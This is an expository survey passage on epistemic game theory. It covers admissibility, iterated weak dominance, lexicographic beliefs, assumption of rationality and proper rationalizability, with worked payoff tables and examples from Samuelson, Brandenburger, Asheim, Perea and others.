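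Samuelson anticipated this reply. If Ann's choice set leaves out B when B is undominated, something other than admissibility must explain the omission, so an analyst who allowed it would be studying admissibility combined with an unstated principle. Samuelson also had a practical reason for separating the two, because the two-stage procedure that Kohlberg and Mertens had considered requires knowing exactly which strategies admissibility alone eliminates. Weakening the requirement would not make the prediction unique either, since all the consistent pairs in the earlier games would still be acceptable.

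This is a good defence if the question is which strategies an analyst may eliminate, but it is less convincing as a description of the players. Ann can know that Bob avoids dominated strategies and also know, from a convention or from experience with him, that he will not play R. The contradiction therefore rules out common knowledge that each player's choice set contains every strategy admissibility does not exclude, but not common knowledge that all players avoid dominated strategies.

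### Removing outcomes instead of strategies

*Weak Dominance* (Hillas and Samet, 2014) drops Samuelson's requirement. In its model, each world specifies not a choice set but the strategy each player actually plays, and players know their own strategies. Ann is rational if no strategy weakly dominates hers against the strategies of Bob's that she considers possible.

In the game with no consistent pair, this rules out (B, R). If Bob plays R, Ann cannot know that he doesn't, so B is weakly dominated given what she knows. But this does not rule out (B, L), because Ann may know that Bob is playing L, and then she loses nothing by playing B. Ann's rationality therefore justifies removing (B, R), but not removing B altogether, which would also eliminate (B, L).

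If Bob plays R, he knows the outcome is not (B, R), so Ann must be playing T. L would then give him 1 instead of 0, so a rational Bob does not play R against T, and (T, R) is removed. Only (T, L) and (B, L) are left.

A two-world model shows that both of these outcomes are compatible with common knowledge of rationality. The players choose (T, L) in one world and (B, L) in the other. Ann knows her own strategy, so she knows which world she is in and that Bob plays L. Bob cannot tell the worlds apart, but L is undominated when Ann may play either row. Both players are rational in both worlds, so their rationality is common knowledge. Samuelson would require R to be in Bob's choice set as well, which would restart the cycle.

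Hillas and Samet use the term "flaws" for the outcomes that this procedure removes. An outcome is a flaw for Ann if she has another strategy that does at least as well as her row against every column where that row still has an outcome left, and strictly better against the column of this outcome. Flaws for Bob are defined in the same way, with rows and columns swapped. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced the procedure in 1994 under a different name.

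A flaw remains a flaw when other outcomes are removed, because the dominating strategy is still never worse against the remaining columns and still strictly better at the flawed outcome. The order of removal therefore does not affect the result. Hillas and Samet (2020), in *Dominance rationality*, proved that players can reach an outcome under common knowledge of this kind of rationality exactly when it survives the repeated removal of flaws. One direction follows from the steps above. For the other, they build a model in which each surviving outcome is a world. In every world, each player knows only their own strategy, and all players are rational.

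In the game with two consistent pairs, the procedure removes only (B, R). Ann may play B and Bob may play R, but they cannot both do so. Choice sets cannot express this restriction, because if B is in Ann's set and R is in Bob's, then (B, R) is also allowed.

The procedure is also more permissive than iterated admissibility. It keeps every outcome that survives repeated removal of weakly dominated strategies in any order, and it never removes a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, because no player could do better there by changing strategy alone. In the three-by-three game it keeps (T, L), (T, C), (M, L) and (B, C). Both iterated admissibility and the consistent pair exclude (B, C), an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 2.

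The result depends on knowledge always being true. If players could be certain of something false, Ann might play B because she was sure Bob would play L, while Bob played R because he was sure Ann would play B. In *Common belief of weak-dominance rationality in strategic-form games*, Bonanno and Tsakas (2018) showed that common belief in this kind of rationality leads to a weaker elimination procedure when beliefs may be false.

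Hillas and Samet also give up some of the caution that made admissibility attractive. B is weakly dominated in the original game, so Ann could switch to another strategy without ever lowering her payoff. Their theory still permits her to play B because it evaluates her strategies only against what she considers possible.

### Choice sets for cautious players

In *Admissibility and common belief*, Asheim and Dufwenberg (2003) keep both caution and choice sets, including the requirement that a choice set contain every strategy the player has no reason to reject. But they give players an additional reason to reject strategies. Ann prefers one strategy to another if it weakly dominates the other either against all of Bob's strategies or against only those in the choice sets she thinks he may have. Her own choice set contains the strategies that are not weakly dominated in either comparison.

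In the game with no consistent pair, B fails the comparison with all of Bob's strategies, whatever Ann thinks his choice set is, so her choice set is always {T}. Both of Bob's columns pass the comparison with all of Ann's strategies, but if he knows that her choice set is {T}, R fails the comparison with that set, so his choice set is {L}. T and B tie against L, but B stays out of Ann's choice set even after she works out Bob's, because it still fails the comparison with all of his strategies. No cycle arises, and the prediction is (T, L).

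Theorists can therefore keep Samuelson's requirement about undominated strategies despite this game. The requirement leads to a contradiction only because his players disregard their reason for caution once they know what the opponent will do.

The general procedure eliminates whole choice sets. It starts with every non-empty set of strategies as a candidate for each player. Each round keeps a candidate only if it is the correct choice set for some belief about which of the opponent's remaining candidates is the true one. Asheim and Dufwenberg call the sets that survive every round fully permissible.

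The game in which Bob has to compare M and B takes three rounds. B is never admissible, so Ann's candidate choice sets after the first round are {T}, {M} and {T, M}. If Bob is sure that her choice set is {T}, he is indifferent and keeps both L and R. If he thinks she might play M, he keeps only L. His candidates after the second round are therefore {L} and {L, R}. Ann would choose only M if she were sure that Bob would play R, but {R} is no longer a candidate for Bob, so the third round removes {M}.

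After that nothing changes. Ann's fully permissible sets are {T} and {T, M}, and Bob's are {L} and {L, R}. A belief about the other player supports each set. Ann keeps M if she thinks Bob may play R, and Bob keeps R if he is sure that Ann will play T. Iterated admissibility gives the single prediction (T, L), which requires Bob to think M more likely than B. Asheim and Dufwenberg's theory does not require this, and it allows for players not knowing each other's choice sets.

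Every finite game has fully permissible sets, but some have no consistent pair. If Ann considers more candidates possible for Bob, she has more beliefs to choose from, and so at least as many candidates of her own. The collections of candidates therefore never grow from round to round, and they never become empty because every belief leads to some choice set. Asheim and Dufwenberg also proved that every strategy in a fully permissible set survives the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which removes weakly dominated strategies once and then strictly dominated strategies repeatedly.

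Fully permissible sets can be more restrictive than that procedure, as in another of their games.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **M** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

T and M always give Ann 1 and B always gives her 0, so her choice set is {T, M} whatever she believes about Bob. Bob must therefore allow for M, which makes L his only acceptable strategy. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure removes B but keeps both L and R, because R is only weakly dominated once B is gone. Iterated admissibility goes on to remove R, which Asheim and Dufwenberg regard as the right answer in this game. Bob has reason to take M more seriously than B regardless of the order of removal, because M is always optimal for Ann and B never is.

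## Lexicographic beliefs and what it means to assume an event

In Samuelson's game without a consistent pair, Ann had to either exclude R or allow for it. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, described beliefs that give her a third option, in which an unlikely possibility affects her choice only when the likelier ones leave her strategies tied.

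Such a belief is a lexicographic probability system (LPS), a finite list of probability distributions μ₀, μ₁, …, μₙ₋₁ over the same states. The first, μ₀, is Ann's primary hypothesis, μ₁ is her secondary hypothesis, and so on. She compares two options by their expected payoffs under μ₀. If they tie, she compares them under μ₁, and continues down the list until one option does better or the list ends. Dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters agree.

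In an example from Blume and colleagues, a die can land on any of its 6 faces, 12 edges or 8 corners. The primary hypothesis gives each face probability 1/6, and the secondary hypothesis gives each edge probability 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. The other pays 1 dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The first bet is better if v is more than 1 and worse if v is less than 1. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the primary hypothesis, but the second is better under the secondary hypothesis because only it pays on an edge.

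No value of v makes the two bets equally good, whereas some value always would under ordinary expected payoffs. With lexicographic beliefs, even a million-dollar prize on an edge cannot make up for losing a one-cent prize on a face. The corners never matter because neither hypothesis gives them any probability, but adding a third distribution over the 8 corners would let payoffs there break any remaining ties.

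Blume and colleagues derive this rule from axioms about preferences. They keep the standard axioms of expected-payoff theory but weaken one, the Archimedean axiom. Under that axiom, if x is better than y and y is better than z, then y is worse than a lottery that almost always yields x and otherwise z, and better than one that almost always yields z and otherwise x. Blume and colleagues require this only when the three options differ in a single state. They also give an equivalent version with one probability distribution whose values may be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number.

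### Samuelson's game with two-level beliefs

Brandenburger and colleagues resolve the contradiction in this game with two-level beliefs. The table lists these beliefs and each strategy's payoffs under them.

| Player | Primary hypothesis | Secondary hypothesis | Expected payoffs, level by level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | Bob plays L | Bob plays R | T: 1, then 1; B: 1, then 0 |
| **Bob** | Ann plays T | Ann plays B | L: 1, then 0; R: 0, then 1 |

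T and B tie under Ann's primary hypothesis, and T does better under her secondary hypothesis. Bob prefers L under his primary hypothesis, so his secondary hypothesis doesn't affect his choice. Ann therefore chooses T and Bob chooses L, and each expects the other's choice.

Samuelson's cycle does not start, because Ann is as confident of L as she can be without excluding R, and the possibility of R still gives her a reason not to choose B.

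### Why full support leads to admissibility

An LPS over a finite set of states has full support if every state has positive probability under at least one of its distributions. Ann's LPS in the table has full support, even though her primary hypothesis assigns R probability zero.

A player with such beliefs never chooses a weakly dominated strategy. Suppose a mixed strategy σ weakly dominates s. Then σ does at least as well as s against everything Bob might play, so its expected payoff is at least as high at every level of Ann's LPS. Against some strategy t of Bob's, σ does strictly better, so its expected payoff is strictly higher at the first level that gives t positive probability. Therefore σ is lexicographically better than s. At least one of the pure strategies in σ must also be better than s, because a mixture cannot be better than s if none of its pure strategies is.

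Another proof turns the LPS into a single distribution. With two levels, this is (1 − r)μ₀ + rμ₁ for some small r. With more levels, a similar mixture of μ₁ and the levels after it replaces μ₁, and so on down the list. *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) proved that if Ann has finitely many options, small enough weights reproduce all of her strict preferences. In Samuelson's game, L then gives Bob 1 − r and R gives him r, so any r below one half works.

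The die example shows why the number of options has to be finite. Under the LPS, the first bet beats the second whenever v is more than 1, but after the mixing it does so only if v is more than 1 + 6r/(1 − r). Whatever r is, the mixture therefore ranks the bets differently from the LPS for some values of v just above 1. If v is limited to a finite list of values, the two rankings agree for all of them when r is small enough.

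In a finite game, any strategy that is optimal under a full-support LPS is also optimal under some ordinary full-support distribution, and is therefore admissible. An ordinary full-support distribution is an LPS with one level, so lexicographic beliefs do not change which strategies a cautious player can justify. They matter because they let a cautious player also be confident that the opponent is rational.

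### Infinitely more likely

In a finite set of states, one state is infinitely more likely than another if it receives positive probability at an earlier level. Blume and colleagues extend this comparison to events, which are sets of states, using preferences between acts. An act assigns a payoff to each state, just as each of Ann's strategies assigns a payoff to each of Bob's. Ann prefers act x to act y given an event if she would prefer x to y once both were changed to have the same payoffs outside the event. She does not learn that the event has occurred.

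Ann considers an event S infinitely more likely than a disjoint event T if payoffs in T can never reverse a strict preference she has conditional on S. Payoffs in T may still break a tie when she is indifferent conditional on S, unlike payoffs in a null event.

With this definition, two events can each be infinitely more likely than a third even though their union is not. Blume and colleagues illustrate the problem with a coin that might land on its edge.

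| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ₀** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **μ₁** | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Heads and tails are each infinitely more likely than edge, but the event "heads or tails" is not. One act pays 2 on heads, and another pays 1 on heads and 1 on tails. Both have an expected payoff of 1 under μ₀. Under μ₁ the first has an expected payoff of 1 and the second 0.5, so the first is better. But if the second act also pays 2 on edge, its expected payoff under μ₁ is 1.5, so it is better than the first. The payoff on edge has reversed a strict preference given "heads or tails", which could not happen if that event were infinitely more likely than edge.

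The problem arises because μ₁ both breaks ties between heads and tails and gives weight to the edge. It cannot arise in a lexicographic conditional probability system (LCPS), which is an LPS whose distributions do not overlap. When there are finitely many states, this means no state has positive probability at more than one level. Blume and colleagues interpret the second distribution of an LCPS as what Ann would believe if she learned that the true state had probability zero under the first. Brandenburger and colleagues work only with LCPSs, which they simply call LPSs.

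In a full-support LCPS over finitely many states, a non-empty event F is infinitely more likely than an event G exactly when every state in F comes at an earlier level than every state in G.

### Assuming an event

Brandenburger and colleagues say that Ann assumes an event E if she considers E infinitely more likely than its complement, the states outside E. In Samuelson's game, Ann assumes that Bob will play L, and he assumes that she will play T.

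In the finite case, Ann assumes an event if it contains everything in her first one or more hypotheses and nothing in any later ones. For example, if Bob has three strategies, L, C and R, and Ann's hypotheses are L, then C, then R, she assumes {L}, {L, C} and {L, C, R}, but not {C} or {L, R}.

The theory also has to cover infinite sets, because a type structure that contains every possible belief has infinitely many types. A uniform distribution over the numbers from 0 to 1 gives each single number probability zero, so comparing individual states no longer works. Brandenburger and colleagues use open sets instead. An open set contains, along with any of its points, everything sufficiently close to that point. An LPS has full support if every non-empty open set has positive probability at some level. For a full-support LCPS, Ann assumes E exactly when there is a level j such that

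1. μᵢ(E) = 1 for every level i up to j,
2. μᵢ(E) = 0 for every level i after j, and
3. if an open set U overlaps E, then μᵢ(U ∩ E) > 0 for some i.

For a finite set, full support already ensures the third condition. For an infinite set, *Supplement to “Admissibility in Games”* (Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler, 2008) gives an example in which omitting this condition produces a bad prediction. The following payoffs fit that example.

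| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

Ann has one type, and Bob has a type for every number from 0 to 1. Bob's type 0 thinks T and B are equally likely, and all his other types give T probability 1/3. L always yields him 1, and C has an expected payoff of 1 for type 0 but only 2/3 for the other types. R yields 0. So Bob is rational if he plays L, or if he is type 0 and plays C.

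Ann's primary hypothesis is that Bob plays L, and her secondary hypothesis is that he plays C or R with equal probability. His type is uniformly distributed under both. T and B tie at both levels, so she can rationally play either.

Ann's primary hypothesis gives probability 1 to the event that Bob is rational. Her secondary hypothesis gives it probability 0, because only type 0 can rationally play C and a uniform distribution gives any single type probability 0. The first two conditions therefore hold. If they were enough for assumption, the analysis would predict T or B for Ann and L or C for Bob. But Ann could not accept this prediction and still play B. If she considered L and C before R, she would prefer T to B, because T and B do equally well against L and T does better against C.

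The third condition rules this out. "Bob plays C" is an open set that overlaps "Bob is rational" at type 0, but Ann gives the overlap probability zero at both levels. She gives weight to C only as an irrational choice, so she does not assume that Bob is rational.

In *Common Assumption of Rationality*, Keisler and Lee (2023) found that how much caution a theory demands determines whether players can assume rationality at every order in type structures that contain all the relevant beliefs.

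### Assumption as a property of preferences

Assumption can also be defined without mentioning probabilities. Brandenburger and colleagues prove that Ann assumes E exactly when her preferences satisfy two axioms. Strict Determination requires that whenever she strictly prefers x to y given E, she also strictly prefers x to y outright. Nontriviality requires that, given any open part of E, she strictly prefers some act to another. Without Nontriviality, Strict Determination could hold just because she never had a strict preference given E.

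The three-part test implies Strict Determination. A strict preference given E must come from one of the levels up to j, because E has probability zero at every later level. At the levels up to j, payoffs outside E have no weight, so the same strict preference holds without conditioning on E.

For the other direction, suppose Ann's primary hypothesis gives E a probability of only 0.9. Let x pay 0.05 on E and nothing elsewhere, and let y pay 1 outside E and nothing on E. Ann prefers x given E. Without conditioning on E, her primary hypothesis gives x an expected payoff of 0.045 and y an expected payoff of 0.1, so she prefers y and Strict Determination fails.

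Certainty is stronger than assumption. Ann is certain of E if she is indifferent between any two acts that differ only outside E. In an LPS, this means that E has probability 1 at every level, not just up to some level j. If there are finitely many states and Ann's LPS has full support, she can be certain only of the event that contains every state. So if any of Bob's strategies would be irrational, she cannot be certain that he is rational, but she can assume it. Under a full-support LCPS, certainty implies assumption.

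### Assuming an event but not a larger one

Ordinary probability-1 belief is monotonic, meaning that anyone who believes an event also believes every event that contains it. Assumption is not monotonic. Brandenburger and colleagues give an example in which the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the points 2 and 3. Ann's primary hypothesis is uniform on [0, 1], and her secondary hypothesis gives 2 and 3 probability one half each. She assumes (0, 1], the interval without 0. She does not assume (0, 1] together with 2, because her secondary hypothesis gives this larger event probability one half, and assumption requires a probability of 0 or 1.

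This seems odd if assuming an event means being confident that it will happen, since adding a state cannot make an event less likely. Brandenburger and colleagues defend it with Strict Determination. If Ann assumes (0, 1], then any strict preference she has given that event is also her preference overall. She takes 2 into account only in her secondary hypothesis, where 3 is just as likely.

Suppose x pays 0.1 at 2 and y pays 1 at 3, and neither pays anything elsewhere. Given the larger event, x is better. But under the secondary hypothesis, x is worth 0.05 and y is worth 0.5, so Ann prefers y. It would be unreasonable to make her choose x just because 2 belongs to the event and 3 does not.

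Adding 0 to (0, 1] causes no such problem, because she does not need her secondary hypothesis to consider 0. She therefore assumes [0, 1] as well. More generally, if she assumes two events at the same level j, she also assumes every measurable event that contains their intersection and lies within their union. Events assumed at the same level have the same closure, meaning they become identical once their boundary points are added. A finite set has no boundary points to add, so she assumes only one event at each level.

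Catonini and De Vito (2023), in *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility*, use a different definition of "infinitely more likely", due to Lo (1999). Ann considers one event infinitely more likely than another if she would rather bet on the first, whatever the sizes of the two prizes. In an LPS, this depends only on the first level at which each event has positive probability. The relation is monotonic, and it makes "heads or tails" infinitely more likely than edge in the coin example. But the notion of belief they build on it is still not monotonic, because it includes a caution requirement that Ann consider every strategy compatible with an event before she considers the event's failure.

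Ann can assume that Bob is rational and that he assumes she is rational, without assuming the larger event that Bob is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore include each of these assumptions separately when they define higher orders of reasoning.

Assumption does satisfy one form of conjunction. If Ann assumes each of the events E₁, E₂, …, even infinitely many of them, she also assumes their intersection. To see why, let j be the lowest level at which she assumes any of them, and let E be an event she assumes at that level. Every event on the list has probability 1 up to level j, so their intersection does too. After level j, E has probability 0, and so does the intersection, which lies inside E. The third condition also carries over, because any open set that meets the intersection also meets E, and so has positive probability at one of the first j levels. A similar argument,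 using the highest level, shows that she assumes the union of the events.

The converse of conjunction fails, because a player can assume the intersection of two events without assuming both events. In the example, Ann assumes (0, 1], which is the intersection of (0, 1] and the larger event that includes 2, but she does not assume the larger event.

### Must the hypotheses be disjoint?

The three-part test works only for an LCPS. Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, object to this restriction. A person can be confident that a coin is fair and, as a secondary hypothesis, think that it is biased towards heads. These hypotheses overlap, because both give heads and tails positive probability, but they are coherent. An LCPS over heads and tails cannot represent this person's preferences. Its first level would have to be the fair coin, which leaves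 no outcome for a second level. The person would then be indifferent between equal bets on heads and tails, whereas with the secondary hypothesis they would choose heads.

There is an axiom that singles out LCPSs, but Dekel and colleagues find that it amounts to little more than requiring that the distributions do not overlap. It gives no independent reason for that requirement.

Non-overlapping beliefs about a whole situation can also imply overlapping beliefs about part of it. In another of their examples, Ann and Bob each choose A, B or C. The primary hypothesis is that each mixes A and B equally, and the secondary hypothesis is that they coordinate on (A, C) or (C, A), with equal probability. These hypotheses have no pair of choices in common. But the first implies that Ann is equally likely to play A or B, and the second that she is equally likely to play A or C, so the beliefs about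 her choice overlap at A. If an analyst treats a player's beliefs in a game as part of the player's beliefs about a larger world, there is no reason to expect the beliefs in the game to form an LCPS.

The same happens in type structures. Ann's primary hypothesis might be that Bob plays L and is of type b₁, and her secondary hypothesis that he plays L and is of type b₂. These are different (strategy, type) pairs with the same strategy. Dekel and colleagues note that Brandenburger and colleagues' result on iterated admissibility needs types whose beliefs about strategies overlap in this way, although their beliefs about strategies and types together must not overlap.

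Blume and colleagues had considered a similar way to remove overlap. In their coin example, they distinguish heads from an honest toss and heads from a dishonest toss that guarantees heads. The honest toss belongs to the primary hypothesis and the dishonest one to the secondary hypothesis, so the two hypotheses have no state in common. But if nobody can tell the two kinds of heads apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, and we cannot infer their separate probabilities from preferences over bets. They concluded that LCPSs alone were not enough.

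### A corrected test

If hypotheses can overlap, the test for assumption needs correcting, even with only two states. Suppose Ann's primary hypothesis is that Bob plays L, and her secondary hypothesis is that he is equally likely to play L or R. If she strictly prefers x to y given L, then x has a higher payoff than y at L, so her primary hypothesis alone makes her strictly prefer x overall. Her preferences therefore satisfy the axioms for assuming L. But her secondary hypothesis gives L probability one half, where the original test requires 0 or 1, so no j satisfies the test.

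Dekel and colleagues show that the second condition cannot simply be dropped. The following example has three states, and E consists of the first two.

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **μ₀** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| **μ₁** | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **μ₂** | 0 | 1 | 0 |

E has probability 1 under μ₀, which gives weight to both of its states, so the first and third conditions hold with j = 0. Let x pay 1 in state 1 only, and let y pay 1 in states 0 and 2. Both have an expected payoff of one half under μ₀. Given E, Ann prefers x, because μ₁ is irrelevant and x has the higher expected payoff under μ₂. Without conditioning on E, she prefers y, because μ₁ comes before μ₂ and y has the higher expected payoff under μ₁. So Ann does not assume E. She needs μ₂ to break the tie between x and y given E, but state 2 becomes relevant before she reaches it.

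The corrected condition allows later distributions to give E positive probability, but within E, each distribution after level j must be a linear combination of the distributions up to level j. That is, for each k > j there must be numbers α₀, …, αⱼ such that μₖ(F) = α₀μ₀(F) + … + αⱼμⱼ(F) for every event F contained in E. If two acts tie given E at all levels up to j, they must then also tie given E at the later levels, so a strict preference given E can only arise at levels where E has probability 1.

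In the two-state example, the secondary hypothesis gives L half the probability that the primary one does, so the condition holds. In the three-state example, μ₂ gives state 0 probability 0 and state 1 probability 1. The condition fails because (0, 1) is not a multiple of (½, ½).

The coefficients may have to be negative. In another three-state example, the distributions are (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (0, 1/2, 1/2), and E again consists of the first two states. With j = 1, the third distribution gives the states in E probabilities 0 and 1/2. This is the second distribution minus half of the first, so Ann assumes E. For an LCPS, the corrected condition is equivalent to the original one, because no state has positive probability under more than one distribution.

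Byung Soo Lee found a different solution in 2013. Several LPSs can represent the same preferences, and Lee proved that Ann assumes an event exactly when at least one LPS that represents her preferences passes the original test. In the example with L and R, we can replace the secondary hypothesis that they are equally likely with certainty of R, and the original test then works. This doesn't change the preferences, because the primary hypothesis gives L probability 1, so acts that tie under it can differ only against R. Likewise, in the example with negative coefficients, an LPS that considers the three states one after another gives the same preferences.

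### Assumption through weak dominance

Dekel and colleagues also examine a weaker requirement, which Asheim and Dufwenberg had proposed in 2003. Under this requirement, Ann must prefer x to y unconditionally whenever x weakly dominates y on E, meaning that x gives at least as high a payoff in every state in E and a higher payoff in at least one. Her other strict preferences given E need not hold unconditionally. In the first three-state example, E fails Strict Determination but meets this requirement, because any act that weakly dominates another on states 0 and 1 is already better under μ₀.

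When there are infinitely many states, "more somewhere" can mean either that the advantage occurs on a set that Ann does not treat as null or that it occurs on a whole open part of E. All three versions of assumption require E to have probability 1 at every level up to some level j, and every open part of E to have positive probability at one or more of those levels. They differ in what they require of the later levels.

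| Version of assumption | Further requirement after level j |
|---|---|
| Strict preference | Within E, later distributions are linear combinations of those up to j |
| Weak dominance, non-null advantage | Any part of E with positive probability later also had it by level j |
| Weak dominance, open advantage | None |

Each version implies the one below it. For finite sets, the two weak-dominance versions coincide, and for an LCPS, the first two versions coincide.

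An LCPS on the numbers from 0 to 1 shows that the last two versions differ. Its primary hypothesis is uniform, its secondary hypothesis puts all probability on 1, and its third puts all probability on 0. Let E contain every number except 1. On E, an act that pays only at 0 is never worse than one that pays only at 1, and it is better at 0, which is not null. But Ann prefers the act that pays at 1, because her secondary hypothesis comes before her third. So she does not assume E in the middle version. She does assume it in the last version, because an advantage at the single point 0 does not cover an open part of E.

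Allowing overlap might have expanded or narrowed the set of strategies predicted in games. More beliefs can justify more strategies, but enlarging the set of rational (strategy, type) pairs can also make it harder to assume that the opponent is rational, because assumption is not monotonic. Dekel and colleagues proved that the three main theorems of Brandenburger and colleagues still hold for unrestricted LPSs under every version of assumption. One links m orders of assuming rationality to m + 1 rounds of iterated admissibility, another describes which strategies players can choose when they assume rationality at every order, and the third shows that in some type structures players cannot assume rationality at every order.

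In a particular type structure, the three versions may allow different strategies, and even have no predictions in common, but across all type structures they allow the same sets of strategies. Someone who observed only the players' choices could not tell which version the players were using.

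## Three ways to combine caution with belief in the other's rationality

Assuming that Bob is rational is one way for Ann to be confident in his rationality without ruling anything out. Perea (2019), in *Epistemic Game Theory Part 2*, compares it with two others, primary belief in rationality and respect for preferences. In all three, Ann expects Bob to play rationally, but they differ in how she must rank the strategies she does not expect.

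Perea uses finite type structures in which each type has a lexicographic belief about the opponent's strategy and type. Ann considers something possible if it has positive probability at some level of her belief. She is cautious if, for every type of Bob's that she considers possible, she considers it possible that this type plays each of his strategies. She does not have to consider every type possible, so she can be certain of what Bob believes without ruling out any of his strategies. This avoids Samuelson's contradiction.

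In Perea's spy game, Ann and Bob each go to one of three pubs, x, y or z. Ann wants to read in peace, so she gets 1 if Bob is in a different pub and 0 if he is in the same one. Bob gets 3 for going to x, 2 for y and 1 for z. He gets 3 more if he can spy on Ann, which is possible only when one of them is in x and the other is in z. Capital letters stand for Ann's choices.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
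| **X** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **Y** | 1, 3 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Z** | 1, 6 | 1, 2 | 0, 1 |

Bob never has a reason to choose y, because x always gives him more. He would choose z if he expected Ann to choose X, and x if he expected her to choose Y or Z. Ann should go to the pub where she thinks Bob is least likely to be, which is the last one if she ranks his three pubs from most to least likely.

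### Primary belief in rationality

Ann primarily believes in Bob's rationality if her primary hypothesis gives positive probability only to (strategy, type) pairs in which the strategy is optimal for the type. Her later hypotheses need only satisfy caution. In the spy game, her primary hypothesis must therefore give y probability zero.

All three of Ann's strategies remain possible even if the condition holds at every level of reasoning, so that Ann is certain that Bob is cautious and primarily believes in her rationality, certain that he is certain of the same about her, and so on. Suppose Ann has one type, which expects z, then y, then x, and Bob has one type, which expects X, then Y, then Z. X is optimal for Ann and z for Bob, so each primarily expects a rational strategy from the other. Other types justify Y and Z in the same way.

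Brandenburger introduced the term "permissible" for such strategies in 1992. Catonini and De Vito (2016), in *Weak Belief and Permissibility*, credit him with proving that the permissible strategies are exactly those that survive the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure, which removes weakly dominated strategies once and then repeatedly removes strictly dominated ones.

The first round follows from caution. For the later rounds, suppose only some of Bob's strategies remain. If Ann's strategy s is optimal for a cautious belief whose primary hypothesis μ gives probability only to those strategies, then s is a best reply to μ, so nothing strictly dominates it against them. Conversely, suppose s is admissible in the original game and nothing strictly dominates it against Bob's remaining strategies. Then s is a best reply to some distribution μ over the remaining strategies, and also to some full-support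 distribution ν over all of Bob's original strategies. If Ann's primary hypothesis is μ and her secondary hypothesis is ν, s is optimal, because no strategy does better under μ and none that ties with s under μ does better under ν.

Weak dominance against the remaining strategies is not enough to exclude s, because μ may leave out those against which s does worse. Asheim and Perea (2019) make the same point with a lemma in *Algorithms for cautious reasoning in games*: a strategy is strictly dominated against a set of opposing strategies exactly when it is weakly dominated against every non-empty subset. Primary belief allows Ann to concentrate on any such subset.

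Another of Perea's games shows how much difference this can make. Ann hides in one of 25 chambers, arranged in a five-by-five square, and Bob searches one of them. He finds her if she is in that chamber or an adjacent one, including diagonally. He gets 1 if he finds her; otherwise she gets 1. The first round leaves Ann the corners, the middle of each side and the centre, and Bob the inner nine chambers. Bob would find her in the centre from any of these nine, so a coin toss between two opposite corners strictly dominates hiding in the centre. Once she avoids the centre, Bob has no reason to search there either. The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure then stops, with eight chambers left for each player.

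Iterated admissibility leaves Ann only the four corners, and Bob only the four inner chambers that touch them. The middle of a side is worse for Ann than a corner because Bob can find her there by searching any of three of his nine chambers, but can find her in the corner by searching only one. Under primary belief, she can still choose the middle of a side if she is sure that Bob will search far away and thinks that, if he makes a mistake, he will most likely search right beside the corner.

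Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, derived the procedure by asking what happens to iterated admissibility if players slightly doubt one another's payoffs. In their model, each player is almost certainly "sane", with the payoffs in the table, but has a small chance of being "crazy" and indifferent between all strategies. A crazy player has no dominated strategies and might play any of them. Such small doubts can undo weak dominance but not strict dominance. Dekel and Fudenberg proved that the strategies that can survive iterated admissibility in games arbitrarily close to the original are exactly those that survive their procedure. Borgers (1994), in *Weak Dominance and Approximate Common Knowledge*, derived the same procedure from approximate common knowledge that players maximise expected payoffs and have full-support beliefs.

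Primary belief has the advantage of requiring no theory of how people make mistakes. Asheim and Perea regard the strategies it excludes as definitely incompatible with repeated belief in rationality and caution, while the other two conditions may exclude more. Dekel and Gul (1997), in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, consider common certainty of rationality the most natural assumption for games in which players move in turn, and this assumption leads to the same procedure as primary belief. Primary belief is also monotonic, like ordinary probability-1 belief and unlike assumption.

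### Respecting the opponent's preferences

Having no theory of mistakes can also be a weakness. Suppose Bob no longer wants to spy, so that x, y and z always give him 3, 2 and 1. Primary belief requires Ann to expect x, but she may still think z is more likely than y and go to Y, even though y is better for Bob than z.

Ann respects Bob's preferences if, whenever a type of Bob she considers possible prefers one strategy to another, she considers it infinitely more likely that this type plays the preferred one. *Iterated Backward Inference* (Schulte 2003) illustrates the condition with someone who can take $300, $200 or $100. An observer who respects this person's preferences expects them to take $300 and, supposing they took less, is sure they took $200. In the game without spying, Ann must rank Bob's pubs in the order x, y, z, so she goes to Z.

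The original spy game takes more steps:

1. Bob prefers x to y whatever he believes, so Ann considers x infinitely more likely than y.
2. Ann therefore prefers Y to X. If Bob is certain that she reasons this way, he considers Y infinitely more likely than X.
3. Bob then prefers y to z, since z is better for him only when Ann plays X.
4. If Ann is certain of all this, she ranks his strategies x, y, z and chooses Z.

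A strategy is properly rationalizable if it is optimal for a cautious type that respects the opponent's preferences, is certain that the opponent does the same, and so on at every level. The idea comes from proper equilibrium, which Roger Myerson defined in 1978. Blume and colleagues showed that, with two players, proper equilibrium is equivalent to caution and respect for preferences when each player is certain of the other's lexicographic belief. Schuhmacher (1999) dropped the equilibrium requirement and modelled mistakes directly. Perea and Roy (2017) write in *A new epistemic characterization of ε-proper rationalizability* that Schuhmacher's condition requires the probability of a to be at most ε times that of b whenever a player believes that the opponent prefers b to a. Proper rationalizability is the limiting case as ε goes to zero.

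In *Proper Consistency*, Asheim (1999) gave the version with lexicographic beliefs and proved it equivalent to Schuhmacher's. Asheim also proved that every strategy a player uses with positive probability in a proper equilibrium is properly rationalizable. Every finite game has a proper equilibrium, so every finite game also has properly rationalizable strategies.

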